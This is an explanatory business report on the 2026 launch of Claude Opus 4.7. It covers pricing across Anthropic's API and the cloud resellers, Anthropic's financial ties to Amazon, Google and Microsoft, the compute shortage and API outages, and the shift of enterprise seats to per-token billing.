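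Anthropic made a similar arrangement with Google, whose platform was still called Vertex AI in April. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that, ideally, a cloud company can run the model with little or no access to its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a rival would need in order to copy it. Microsoft began selling Claude later than the other two, and Foundry customers pay through their Microsoft account.

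Anthropic's price list of 12 May, less than four weeks after the launch, gives these prices for Opus 4.7, in dollars per million input and output tokens:

| Seller | Standard | Regional | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | $5 / $25 | $5.50 / $27.50 (US only) | $2.50 / $12.50 |
| Amazon Bedrock | $5 / $25 | $5.50 / $27.50 | Not offered |
| Google Vertex AI | $5 / $25 | $5.50 / $27.50 | $2.50 / $12.50 |
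| Microsoft Foundry | $5 / $25 | Not offered | Not offered |

Prompt caching at the standard rate cost the same from every seller. The list also includes Claude Platform on AWS, which gives customers Anthropic's own API but bills them through Amazon's marketplace. Its invoices use "Claude Consumption Units", worth one cent each, so a million input tokens of Opus 4.7 appear as 500 units.

### Was the Amazon version a preview?

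Anthropic's and Amazon's documents suggest that Bedrock offered Opus 4.7 as a finished product, though some accounts of the launch describe it as a preview, a type of release that companies often avoid for important work. Anthropic's announcement called the model "generally available" and listed Bedrock among the places where customers could get it that day, with no separate status for Amazon. Amazon's model card gives 16 April as the launch date and has no preview label.

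The most natural reading of the card and Anthropic's announcement is that the full release was on 16 April. The card is the weaker evidence because it dates from November, and Amazon could have removed a label by then. The announcement dates from the launch, but "available" could in principle cover a preview on one platform.

### Regional processing

The 10% surcharge for limiting where a request can go raises the cost of the example agent session, with caching, from $3.40 to $3.74.

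In May, the United States was the only region that customers of Anthropic's own API could choose. A German company that had to keep its data in the European Union could do so on Bedrock, but Anthropic's price list had no such option for direct customers.

Bedrock's regional option can send a request outside the Amazon region, and sometimes the country, it came from. Amazon's model card lists the United States, Europe, Japan and Australia as the four areas. A request from Frankfurt may go to any of six cities or regions in the EU. One from Zurich may be processed there or sent to any of the same six, and one from central Canada may be processed in the United States. Fifteen of the 33 Amazon regions on the card, including Singapore, Mumbai and São Paulo, have only worldwide routing. A second technical interface keeps requests within a single region, but it is available in only five places.

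The surcharge can also distort price comparisons. LLM Reference's *Claude Opus 4.7 — Available Providers* (2026) ranks Bedrock as the most expensive of six sellers, at $11 a month for 1 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, compared with $10 from the others. The site uses Amazon's regional rate. At the worldwide rate, Bedrock also costs $10.

### Missing discounts

The lack of a batch price made a bigger difference than the surcharge. Suppose a company uses Bedrock to sort insurance claims overnight, with 1 billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens a month. Anthropic's May list includes a batch price for Opus 4.6 on Bedrock, so the older model would cost $3,750 a month. Opus 4.7 had only the standard price there, so the same number of tokens would cost $7,500. If the new tokenizer also produced 35% more tokens, the bill would reach $10,125, or 2.7 times the Opus 4.6 bill,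 even though the list price was unchanged.

The company could avoid the increase by staying on Opus 4.6, or most of it by moving the job to Anthropic or Google. Amazon's model card shows that Opus 4.7 doesn't support Flex, Amazon's other discount for work that can wait. The model also doesn't support the Priority tier, which gives faster responses at a higher price, or the Reserved tier, which guarantees capacity for customers who commit to a fixed term.

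Anthropic announced task budgets for its own API and didn't mention the cloud platforms, so developers who wanted to try the feature on launch day had a reason to buy directly from Anthropic.

### Why companies bought through a cloud platform

Bedrock's standard price was no lower than that of Anthropic's API, and in some cases Bedrock offered fewer features. A company could still have good reasons to buy there.

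Many large companies commit to spending a minimum amount with a cloud provider over several years in return for lower prices. Depending on the contract, other companies' products bought through the provider can count towards the minimum. For example, a company that has promised Amazon $10 million for the year but is on course to spend only $9 million still owes the last $1 million. If Claude counts towards the commitment, the company can buy $1 million of Claude on Bedrock at no extra cost, whereas the same purchase from Anthropic would add $1 million to its total costs.

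Buying from an existing supplier also saves administrative work. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list Amazon's security and compliance arrangements and its single bill among Bedrock's attractions. A bank that already keeps customer records on AWS has usually approved Amazon's security and signed its contracts. Adding a model through Bedrock may take much less time than approving a new supplier, although the bank still has to accept Anthropic's terms. The bank can also try models from several companies without opening an account with each.

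These advantages matter most to large organizations with existing cloud contracts. A small software company with no spending commitment would gain little from Bedrock and would give up the batch discount.

### What Anthropic gained

In a confidential draft of its stock-market filing, which Reuters obtained in September, Anthropic told investors that the cloud companies gave it access to customers its own sales staff would have taken years to reach. Anthropic wrote that the sales networks of Amazon, Google and Microsoft gave it a reach that no single organization could easily match, according to Long Yue's account of the draft, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*.

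Selling through Bedrock also gave Anthropic computing power, because Amazon supplies the machines and earns money as customers use the model. Anthropic typically rents servers on contracts of several years and pays for them whether or not customers use them. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe the Bedrock arrangement as more expensive for Anthropic but less of a commitment, with Amazon taking on more of the risk that demand falls short.

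The analysts understand that Amazon receives a flat fee for the infrastructure and a share of the revenue, with further terms that apply when sales pass certain levels. Using their own financial model, they estimate Amazon's operating margin on Bedrock at about 55% in early 2026, well above what it would earn from renting out the same machines. Such a contract would give Amazon's sales staff a strong reason to recommend Claude, but neither Amazon nor Anthropic has published these terms.

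In return, Anthropic gave up part of each sale and some control over a channel that brought in nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

### Investors, suppliers, sellers and competitors

Anthropic buys computing power from the same companies that sell its model, and those companies also invest in it. The table shows how large these ties were by autumn 2026. The figures for purchase commitments come from Anthropic's amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

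| Company | Investment in Anthropic | Anthropic's minimum computing purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18 billion by 30 June 2026 | $110.0 billion |
| Google | Up to $40 billion pledged in April 2026 | $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft | Took part in the February 2026 round | $44.9 billion |

Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the cloud companies deliver it.

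Amazon and Anthropic expanded their partnership in the month Opus 4.7 came out. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with AWS over the next decade, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction of the company's finances by the investor site Augment. Under the same agreement, Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones. The full $25 billion would cover up to a quarter of Anthropic's promised spending.

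Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) reports that in one quarter of the first half of 2026, Amazon recorded more income from its Anthropic stake than from its advertising business.

Google owned about 14% of Anthropic by June, under a cap of 15%, according to Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026). Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, according to contracts attached to Anthropic's IPO filing and described in Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Part of that revenue comes from Claude sales on Google's platform, so Google can influence the figure that determines its own payments.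 A March agreement also let Google buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price.

Neither company can use its shares to control Anthropic. Amazon agreed to cap its stake at 12%, and Anthropic's October filing describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners". The two companies' influence comes from the computing power they supply and the customers they bring.

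Microsoft had the smallest purchase commitment of the three, the most limited version of Opus 4.7, and the closest ties to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the vast majority of Microsoft's AI computing capacity goes to OpenAI under long-term contracts. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models next to Claude, so it earns money whichever a customer picks. Amazon had recently gained the right to sell OpenAI's models too.

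### How the roles can conflict

Anthropic's public filing lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as both cloud providers and competitors. Its confidential draft was more specific about the risks. According to Long Yue, Anthropic warned in the draft that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and make it harder to get computing power. It added that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which could affect how they allocate capacity and how hard they promote Claude.

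Google has the clearest conflict of interest, because it doesn't have enough chips for its own Gemini models, its other cloud customers and Claude. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues find that Google was adding much less capacity for selling Claude than Amazon was. They attribute this to a general shortage, which would affect Claude even if Google didn't want to favour Gemini. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the shortage or a preference for Gemini is the cause.

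Amazon had more to lose from giving Claude customers poor service. The same analysts estimated that more than 80% of Bedrock's customers used Anthropic's models, so poor service would have damaged Amazon's own fast-growing business and the value of its stake in Anthropic. This dependence protects Anthropic only while Claude remains the model that Bedrock's customers want most, and Amazon's deal with OpenAI gives those customers an alternative.

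At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it. Anthropic also warned in the draft that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow, even where it had a direct contract with the customer.

Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence that any partner had acted against Anthropic. If one did, Anthropic could not easily leave, because it had promised the three companies at least $276 billion. Many of its own customers could reduce their use or leave at short notice.

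### Coding tools and other resellers

Programmers could also use Claude through other companies' products. Coding tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot sell access to models from several companies under their own plans, so what a programmer pays depends on both the plan and Anthropic's token prices. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, therefore sells Claude both to developers building software and to programmers who want a finished tool. LLM Reference lists OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway, which pass requests straight to the model, at $5 and $25 in October, the same as buying directly from Anthropic.

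### Limits on government sales

The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and was itself the main buyer affected. By mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), so up to a third may still have depended on Claude two months after the launch.

Amazon runs separate data centres, called GovCloud, for sensitive US government work. Anthropic's May price list includes Opus 4.6 on GovCloud at $6 and $30, a 20% premium, but has no GovCloud price for Opus 4.7.

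## What drove demand, and could Anthropic supply it?

Customers were using agents more, especially Claude Code, and an agent uses far more tokens than a person chatting with Claude. Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve them reliably. Its API was down about 1% of the time in early 2026, and the company cut subscribers' usage limits at busy hours. The large computing deal it announced on 6 April would not supply any capacity until 2027.

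### Coding agents

Claude Code works in a loop, reading a codebase, planning changes, making them with ordinary programming tools, checking the result and adjusting, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a $30 billion revenue run rate*. The programmer sets the goal and decides which changes to keep. VentureBeat reports average use of 20 hours a week per developer.

An agent session can use many times more tokens than a chat. Suppose someone asks Claude ten questions of 100 tokens each and gets ten answers of 400 tokens each. Each request resends the earlier exchanges, so the conversation uses about 27,500 tokens in total. The $3.40 agent session in the earlier price example used about 2.05 million tokens, or about 75 times as many.

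Anthropic released Claude Code to the general public in May 2025, and the product's annualized revenue reached $1 billion within six months. By 12 February 2026 it was above $2.5 billion, and Anthropic said it had more than doubled since the start of the year. Weekly users doubled over the same six weeks, so much of the new revenue probably came from new users rather than heavier use by existing ones. Business subscriptions quadrupled. Anthropic also cited an estimate that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and that this percentage had doubled in a month.

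Claude Code accounted for at least a quarter, and probably less than a third, of Anthropic's revenue growth between the new year and mid-February. Total annualized revenue rose by about $5 billion in that period, while Claude Code's rose by at least $1.25 billion, to about 18% of the total. These figures don't support VentureBeat's description of Anthropic's growth as largely "a single-product story". Coding as a whole mattered more than Claude Code alone, because Cursor and similar tools buy Claude through the API, and their payments don't count as Claude Code revenue.

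### Office agents and large customers

In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, an office agent that reads files, moves between applications and carries out multi-step tasks. Anthropic supplied eleven plugins that adapt Cowork to roles such as sales, law or finance.

*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its October filing that Cowork's adoption had outpaced Claude Code's at the same point after release. The comparison favors Cowork. Anthropic's annualized revenue was a little over $1 billion when Claude Code came out as a preview in February 2025 and about $9 billion when Cowork came out, so Cowork had many more existing customers to draw on.

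Enterprise users who didn't write code also spent little, averaging less than $75 a month, according to Rijo's account of the filing. At Opus 4.7's prices, $75 would buy about 22 sessions like the $3.40 example, or roughly one per working day. By April, Cowork had been out for only three months, so it probably added much less to the strain on Anthropic's computers than coding did.

The number of customers spending more than $1 million a year with Anthropic grew from about a dozen in early 2024 to more than 500 in February 2026. On 6 April Anthropic put the number at more than 1,000, which means it had doubled in less than two months. The spending is annualized, so a customer could qualify by spending about $83,000 in a month.

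More customers were spending heavily, but this count doesn't measure how much of Anthropic's revenue came from them. A thousand companies spending $1 million each would bring in $1 billion, a thirtieth of the total. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than doubled between the two announcements, so many of the companies added to the count could be existing customers who spent more.

*Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists Uber and Netflix among the companies using Claude Code more. Consumers also added to demand. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that many people had switched from ChatGPT and other rivals after the supply-chain-risk designation.

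### How often Claude was unavailable

The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic's API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April. *AI's Computing Power Demand Exhausts Global Supply, Constraining Growth* (Low, 2026) reprints the article with monthly figures from Anthropic. The last column converts the monthly figures into hours.

| Month | API availability | Approximate downtime |
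|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 99.82% | 1.3 hours |
| November 2025 | 99.73% | 1.9 hours |
| December 2025 | 99.81% | 1.4 hours |
| January 2026 | 99.53% | 3.5 hours |
| February 2026 | 99.24% | 5.1 hours |
| March 2026 | 98.32% | 12.5 hours |

Over a full year, 98.95% availability would mean about 92 hours of downtime. Software companies typically promise their customers 99.99%, which allows 53 minutes, or about a hundredth as much, though established services sometimes miss that target. Availability had improved only slightly by late April, when Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put it at about 99.05% over 90 days and called that substandard for business use.

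These percentages may overstate uptime, because all the major AI companies are lenient in how they calculate downtime, Alderson writes in *Is the AI compute crunch here*. The 30-day figures Alderson copied from Anthropic's status page in early March also differ by product: 98.92% for the Claude website, 99.26% for the API and 99.68% for Claude Code. None of these figures covers Claude on Bedrock.

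Anthropic lost some business because its service was unreliable. David Hsu, the chief executive of the software company Retool, told the Journal that he considered Opus 4.6 the best model for businesses and preferred it for Retool's agent product, but had switched the product to an OpenAI model because "Anthropic has just been going down all the time". When a company builds a model into its own product, an outage at the supplier also takes down that product, so a more reliable model can be worth more even if it is slightly weaker.

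The Journal reported that other business customers besides Hsu had been switching. Their departures were small next to Anthropic's growth, since the number of million-dollar customers doubled during the same weeks. But Hsu's case shows that Anthropic's customers could leave quickly, even when they preferred its model.

### Limits on subscribers

In late March Anthropic reduced the number of tokens that subscribers could use between 5 a.m. and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Those hours cover the morning and early afternoon on the US east coast and the afternoon in much of Europe. One user complained of reaching the Claude Code limit in about 45 minutes, after weeks without reaching it. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, Anthropic also temporarily doubled the allowance outside busy hours to spread the load.

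Limiting subscribers' usage made commercial sense because they kept paying a fixed fee unless they cancelled, while Anthropic lost revenue on every API request it turned away. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that Anthropic was prioritizing customers who used its own products and API.

Other companies were also short of computing power. GitHub announced new limits for Copilot on 10 April, citing rapid growth and intensive use. OpenAI moved business customers of its coding agent, Codex, to billing by the token, and decided to close its video generator, Sora, partly to free up chips. Traffic on OpenAI's API had risen from 6 billion tokens a minute in October to 15 billion in late March. The hourly rent for one of Nvidia's newest chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months. Anthropic therefore couldn't easily relieve its own shortage by renting more machines at short notice.

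### The agreement with Google and Broadcom

On 6 April Anthropic announced its largest computing agreement up to then. Google and the chip company Broadcom would supply "multiple gigawatts" of capacity, mostly in the United States, starting in 2027. Gigawatts measure electrical power, which the industry uses to describe the size of data centres. The capacity would consist of tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom.

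Anthropic didn't give the deal's exact size. The next day, DataCenterNews' *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal with Google, Broadcom* (2026) put it at roughly 3.5 gigawatts, while Quiroz-Gutierrez and VentureBeat gave five gigawatts in May. The deal was very large by either figure, but it couldn't help customers in 2026.

A month later, on 6 May, Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI had built. This gave it more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month. Colossus 1 was less than a tenth of the size of the Google and Broadcom deal, but it was more useful in the short term because it already existed.

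Anthropic could have reserved more capacity earlier, but it would have had to pay for it even if demand fell short. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) summarises Dario Amodei's view that losing some customers for a while is better than bankrupting the company by overestimating demand. If Anthropic buys too little, it can catch up later, as long as the customers it disappointed come back.

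### What grew 80-fold?

Amodei explained the shortage at Anthropic's developer conference on 6 May. The company had planned for anything from slight to tenfold growth in a year, but in the first quarter, he said, it saw "80x growth per year in revenue and usage". That figure is an annualized rate, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*.

The 80 is therefore a yearly rate calculated from three months of growth. A company that triples every quarter ends the year 81 times as large (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), so Amodei's remark means that Anthropic roughly tripled between January and March.

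Anthropic's other figures fit this reading. Annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so tripling by the end of March would bring it to about $27 billion. VentureBeat lists $19 billion in March, and Anthropic announced more than $30 billion on 6 April. These figures test only the part of the statement about revenue, because Anthropic published no comparable series for usage.

The 80-fold growth figure was a yearly rate for the first quarter, as Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported, but some headlines got it wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article describes it correctly in the text, but its headline says Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter, which would have meant annualized revenue of $720 billion by April. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a New York Times headline that Anthropic "could grow by 80 times this year", but Amodei wasn't forecasting that. He said he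 hoped the pace would not continue and that he would prefer "a mere 10x", according to traeai's *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*.

Comparing 80-fold annual growth with the planned tenfold also makes the shortage sound worse than it was. VentureBeat describes growth as beating Anthropic's forecasts "by a factor of eight", but revenue would reach eight times the forecast only after a full year at those rates. Tenfold growth in a year is about 1.8-fold in a quarter, which would have taken annualized revenue from $9 billion to $16 billion by the end of March. It actually reached about $27 billion, some 70% above the top of Anthropic's planning range. That is still a serious shortfall for a company whose suppliers need years to build data centres, and it is enough to explain crowded servers at busy hours.

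### Did the shortage shape Anthropic's decisions in April?

The link is clearest for the limits on subscribers. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) in late April that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours", and that computing power was a constraint. When it announced the Colossus 1 deal, which secured more capacity, it ended the peak-hour reductions for Pro and Max subscribers, doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on most paid plans, and raised the API limits for Opus models.

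There is weaker evidence that a lack of capacity caused the decline in quality that many Claude Code users reported that spring. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* asks whether it led Anthropic to make Claude worse, and some users suspected deliberate rationing. Anthropic blamed three bugs that had affected Claude Code since 4 March. It had missed them in its internal tests, and when users first complained, it said it couldn't reproduce the problem. The delay in finding the bugs helps explain why users distrusted Anthropic's account, but it doesn't show that the account was false.

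Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that developers also saw Anthropic's blocking of some third-party tools as a sign of a shortage. That is plausible, because such tools can run agents for hours on a fixed-price subscription. It also fits Cherny's remark about putting Anthropic's own products and API first.

The move to usage-based billing for large companies is harder to attribute to the spring shortage. Anthropic introduced it late in 2025, when the API was still available more than 99.7% of the time. Heavy users on a fixed fee cost Anthropic money, so it would have had a reason to make the change even with plenty of chips. The shortage gave it another reason to keep the policy, because charging for each token discourages waste.

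Scarcity is the weakest explanation for the terms of the Opus 4.7 launch. A seller that can't meet demand would normally consider raising its price, but Anthropic left the list price unchanged, though the Journal noted that an increase could be dangerous while AI companies were competing fiercely for users. Anthropic also raised Claude Code's default effort level and let the model accept larger images, which both tend to increase the computation per request. If saving capacity had been its main aim in April, it could have made neither change.

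## How did enterprise billing change, and who paid more?

In November 2025, Anthropic began replacing company seats that included a usage allowance with a $20 seat plus a charge for every token. Existing customers moved to the new terms when they renewed. A company that had been paying $200 for a seat would pay more if the employee used more than $180 of tokens a month. For a $40 seat the threshold was only $20, so companies could pay more for office workers as well as for programmers.

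### The old contract

Companies used to choose between a Standard seat at $40 a month and a Premium seat at $200, according to *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026). Both included a usage allowance, which Anthropic described in August 2025 as "enough usage for a typical workday" (quoted in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison, 2026). Employees who reached the limit could continue if their company paid for more. Larger customers also got 10% to 15% off API prices.

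A company therefore knew most of its bill in advance. A hundred Standard seats cost $4,000 a month, however much the staff used Claude.

### The new contract

Anthropic's support page *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* sets out the current terms. It matches press reports on most points, but it does not list a seat price or a minimum commitment.

| Term | Press reports | Anthropic's support page |
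|---|---|---|
| Seat fee | $20 per user per month | A monthly price per user, payable annually; no amount given |
| Usage included | None | None |
| Price of usage | API rates, without the old discounts | Standard API rates, plus 10% for US-only processing |
| Minimum spending | A monthly commitment | None mentioned |
| Old seats | End at renewal | End at renewal |

The $20 price comes from an Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users*. Tarre and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* both give two prices instead, $10 for business users and $20 for technical staff. These are probably the prices of two earlier seats, Chat and Chat + Claude Code, which Anthropic merged into one in February 2026. Companies that still have the earlier seats keep them until they renew.

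How a company pays for tokens depends on how it bought the plan. If it signed up online, it buys credits in advance, which all its employees share. When the credits run out, Claude stops working for everyone until an administrator buys more. If it signed up through Anthropic's sales staff, it gets a monthly invoice for whatever its employees used, and spending can keep rising unless the company sets a limit.

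Administrators can set spending limits for the whole organization or for one person. A company that wanted to keep its old maximum of $200 a seat each month could limit each programmer to $180 of tokens. In October 2026 Anthropic also introduced shared budgets for teams (Anthropic, *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise*, 2026).

The seats are still a fixed cost. Companies pay for a year of them in advance, and those that signed up online can't remove any during that year. At $20 a month each, a hundred seats cost $24,000 a year, excluding token usage.

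### Was there a minimum commitment?

Tarre reports that customers also had to commit to a monthly amount, which Anthropic set from its estimate of their usage, and pay it even if they used less. 1worktech's *The Anthropic Pricing Shift Is a Signal, Not a Surprise* also describes "committed, pre-paid token consumption", and Forrester advises its clients on negotiating the commitment.

On its support page, however, Anthropic says that customers who buy through its sales staff pay each month for their "actual consumption". Both accounts could be right, because a support page describes the standard plan, and a large customer's negotiated contract can add a commitment. Some customers probably had commitments, since several outside accounts mention them, but those accounts don't show that every customer did.

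A company that must commit to a set amount of usage can pay more under the new contract, even if its actual usage would have lowered its bill. Suppose a company paid $4,000 a month for 100 office workers' Standard seats, and each worker now uses $10 of tokens a month. Under the new contract, the seats cost $2,000 and the tokens $1,000, for a total 25% lower than before. If Anthropic had estimated $50 of usage per person and required the company to commit to it, the bill would be $7,000, or 75% higher.

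### When did the change take effect?

The Information reported the new billing on 14 April 2026. Anthropic's spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company had introduced it in November 2025.

Gizmodo checked archived copies of the support page and found that by January it described a seat fee plus usage costs. By February Anthropic was putting all new Enterprise customers on the new terms but letting existing customers keep their old seats. Under a later version, those customers move to the new seat at their next renewal. The archived copies show that the change came at least three months before the press reports, though the November date comes from Anthropic itself.

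The change seemed new in April because of when contracts came up for renewal. Willison notes that enterprise customers tend to sign for a year. A company that renewed in October 2025 could have kept its old seats until October 2026, while one that renewed in April got the new billing and the new tokenizer in the same month.

Forrester dates the announcement to May 2026, which is too late for the seat prices because Tarre had already described them on 18 April. Forrester's article also covers separate monthly credits for automated use of Claude, such as scripts and programs built with Anthropic's agent toolkit, and the May date may refer to those credits.

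A spokesperson told The Information that the new billing didn't apply to businesses paying for fewer than 150 users, PYMNTS reported. But according to Anthropic's support page, which lists no such exemption, it applies to every new Enterprise plan. The spokesperson may have meant the Team plan, which still includes some usage.

### The break-even point

Ignoring discounts and commitments, the new contract costs the same as the old one when

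**monthly usage at API prices = old seat price − $20**

That is $180 for a Premium seat and $20 for a Standard seat. At Opus 4.7's list price without caching, $180 buys 16 million input tokens ($80) and 4 million output tokens ($100), and $20 buys 2 million input tokens ($10) and 400,000 output tokens ($10).

With caching, a user can process more tokens before reaching the same dollar threshold. The agent session in the earlier price example costs $3.40 with caching, so a programmer would reach $180 after about 53 sessions, or two to three per working day. Someone replacing a Standard seat would reach $20 after six sessions.

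The table shows one employee's new monthly cost, assuming the old allowance would have covered all their usage. That is unlikely for heavy usage on a Standard seat, so those entries are blank.

| Usage at API prices | New cost | Change from $40 seat | Change from $200 seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $25 | −$15 | −$175 |
| $20 | $40 | None | −$160 |
| $75 | $95 | +$55 | −$105 |
| $180 | $200 | | None |
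| $380 | $400 | | +$200 |
| $580 | $600 | | +$400 |

The tokenizer change made the thresholds easier to reach. Text that cost $180 in tokens on Opus 4.6 would cost $243 on Opus 4.7 if the token count rose by 35%, bringing the employee's total cost to $263.

### Heavy users or light users?

Fredrik Filipsson, co-founder of Redress Compliance, which helps businesses negotiate software licences, expected the cost of heavy users to double or even triple, according to PYMNTS. For a Premium seat, doubling means $380 of usage a month and tripling $580. That would cover about five or eight of the $3.40 agent sessions per working day, a plausible number for a programmer who relies on Claude Code.

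Filipsson's estimate of a threefold increase also holds only if the old usage allowance was generous. Suppose a Premium seat covered only $300 of usage, and a programmer used $580. If the company got 15% off the remaining $280, it would have paid $438 under the old contract. The new cost of $600 would then be 37% higher.

Willison's usage suggests that Anthropic's fixed-price plans could be very generous. On a $100-a-month individual Max plan, Willison used Claude Code tokens over 30 days that would have cost $1,199.79 through the API. If a Premium seat had covered as much usage, a company's bill for it would have risen from $200 to about $1,220, or six times as much. This is only a rough guide, because a Max plan isn't an Enterprise seat and the limits may have differed.

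The lightest users now cost less, although The Register's account says light users lose more. Someone who uses $5 of tokens a month costs $25 instead of $40. A minimum commitment could reverse that saving, as in the example of the 100 office workers. An employee who is a light user by a programmer's standards could also use more than $20 of tokens a month. That employee would cost more than on the old Standard seat, and the percentage increase could be larger than for many programmers.

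### What the average user spent

Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month in the third quarter of 2026, according to Anthropic's October filing. This is the best evidence on ordinary use. The top 5% of Enterprise users who did use Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, or up to about $1,500 a month. Both figures appear in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

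Rijo calls the first group "non-coding" users, but membership depends on which product they used, so it would include a programmer who asks for code in the chat window. The group also includes Cowork users, so the $75 covers more than chat.

It isn't clear whether the $75 includes the $20 seat fee. The average user cost up to $75 in total if it does, or up to $95 if it doesn't. Anthropic gave only an upper limit, so the true average could be somewhat lower. At the upper limit, both totals are well above the $40 price of a Standard seat and well below the $200 price of a Premium seat. The average user outside Claude Code may therefore have cost about twice as much under the new contract as on a Standard seat, which somewhat supports The Register's account.

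However, a few heavy users can raise the average well above what most employees cost. If nine employees each use $5 of tokens and the tenth uses $505, the average is $55, but nine of the ten cost less than they did on Standard seats. The average may also include companies that hadn't yet renewed and were still paying for old seats.

A hypothetical company with 80 office workers on Standard seats and 20 programmers on Premium seats paid $7,200 a month. Under the new contract, each programmer uses $300 of tokens.

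| Usage per office worker | New monthly bill | Change | From office workers | From programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $8,800 | +22% | −$800 | +$2,400 |
| $55 | $12,400 | +72% | +$2,800 | +$2,400 |

In the second case, the office workers raise the bill more than the programmers do, even though each office worker's token use costs less than a fifth as much at API prices. This is because there are four times as many office workers and their old seats were cheap.

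This comparison probably overstates the effect of the billing change. Cowork came out only in January 2026, so some of the $55 would pay for work that employees weren't giving to Claude when their companies bought Standard seats. An employee who used that much might also have exceeded a Standard seat's allowance, and the company would then already have been paying for extra usage.

SemiAnalysis found that many technology-minded Fortune 500 companies still spent well under $2,000 a year per employee (less than $167 a month) on AI from all suppliers, mostly in engineering and data science. These figures are averaged across all employees, including those who never use AI and so lower the average, which means they aren't directly comparable with the figures for Claude users.

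### Why charge for usage?

Forrester explains that a fixed price depends on most people using much less than their allowance. Agents broke that assumption because an automated script can run all night, while a person can only ask so many questions in a day. 1worktech estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times more tokens per task.

Suppose a company pays $2,000 a month for ten Premium seats. If nine employees use $50 of tokens each and one uses $1,200, their usage totals $1,650 at API prices, which is less than the company pays. If two more employees start using $1,200 each, the total rises to $3,950, almost twice what the company pays. Anthropic wouldn't necessarily lose money, since processing a token should cost it less than the API price. But each new heavy user would increase its costs without adding revenue.

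Charging for tokens removes that problem and lets the customer see what each task costs. A manager can see that a programmer's agent used $40 of tokens on a task and judge whether it was worth it. Under the old contract, the same work would have seemed free until the programmer reached the limit.

Anthropic may also have changed its billing because computing power was scarce. Tarre argues that usage-based billing made it easier for Anthropic to sign large contracts without first securing enough chips to support broad use at a fixed price.

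Willison puts more weight on demand, believing that coding agents had become useful enough for companies to pay full price, so Anthropic no longer needed to sell usage at a deep discount. Forrester, less flatteringly, compares the old seats to a free first sample that gets customers used to a product before they have to pay for it. The two explanations can both be true, because customers accept the end of a discount more readily once they rely on the product.

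### What buyers objected to

The main complaint was that bills became harder to predict. A finance department could multiply the number of seats by a price under the old contract, but under the new one it has to forecast employees' token use, which depends on the model they choose, how much they use agents and how long those agents run.

The change also moved risk to the customer. Under the old contract, Anthropic bore the cost when employees used more than expected within their allowance, and the customer wasted money when they used less. With usage-based billing and no commitment, the customer's bill rises and falls with use. With a commitment, the customer still pays for every token above the estimate, but it also pays for unused tokens when use falls below it.

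NPI Financial, which advises companies on technology purchases, said the new terms would raise costs for most organizations, according to Tarre. It told buyers to ask how Anthropic had calculated their expected usage and to seek concessions to make up for the lost API discounts. Forrester suggests measuring the commitment over a year instead of a month, so that a busy month can offset a quiet one. It also recommends agreeing in advance on a price for usage above the commitment.

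These advisers have a commercial interest in the problem, since NPI Financial and Redress Compliance help companies buy software, and Forrester sells guidance on AI costs. The old and new prices support their warning about heavy users. NPI Financial's claim about most organizations is harder to check, because it depends on how many employees had each kind of seat and how much they used Claude.

Forrester's clients also complained that Anthropic had been unclear about what was changing and why. Some thought the company had presented the new terms as a benefit when heavy users would pay much more.

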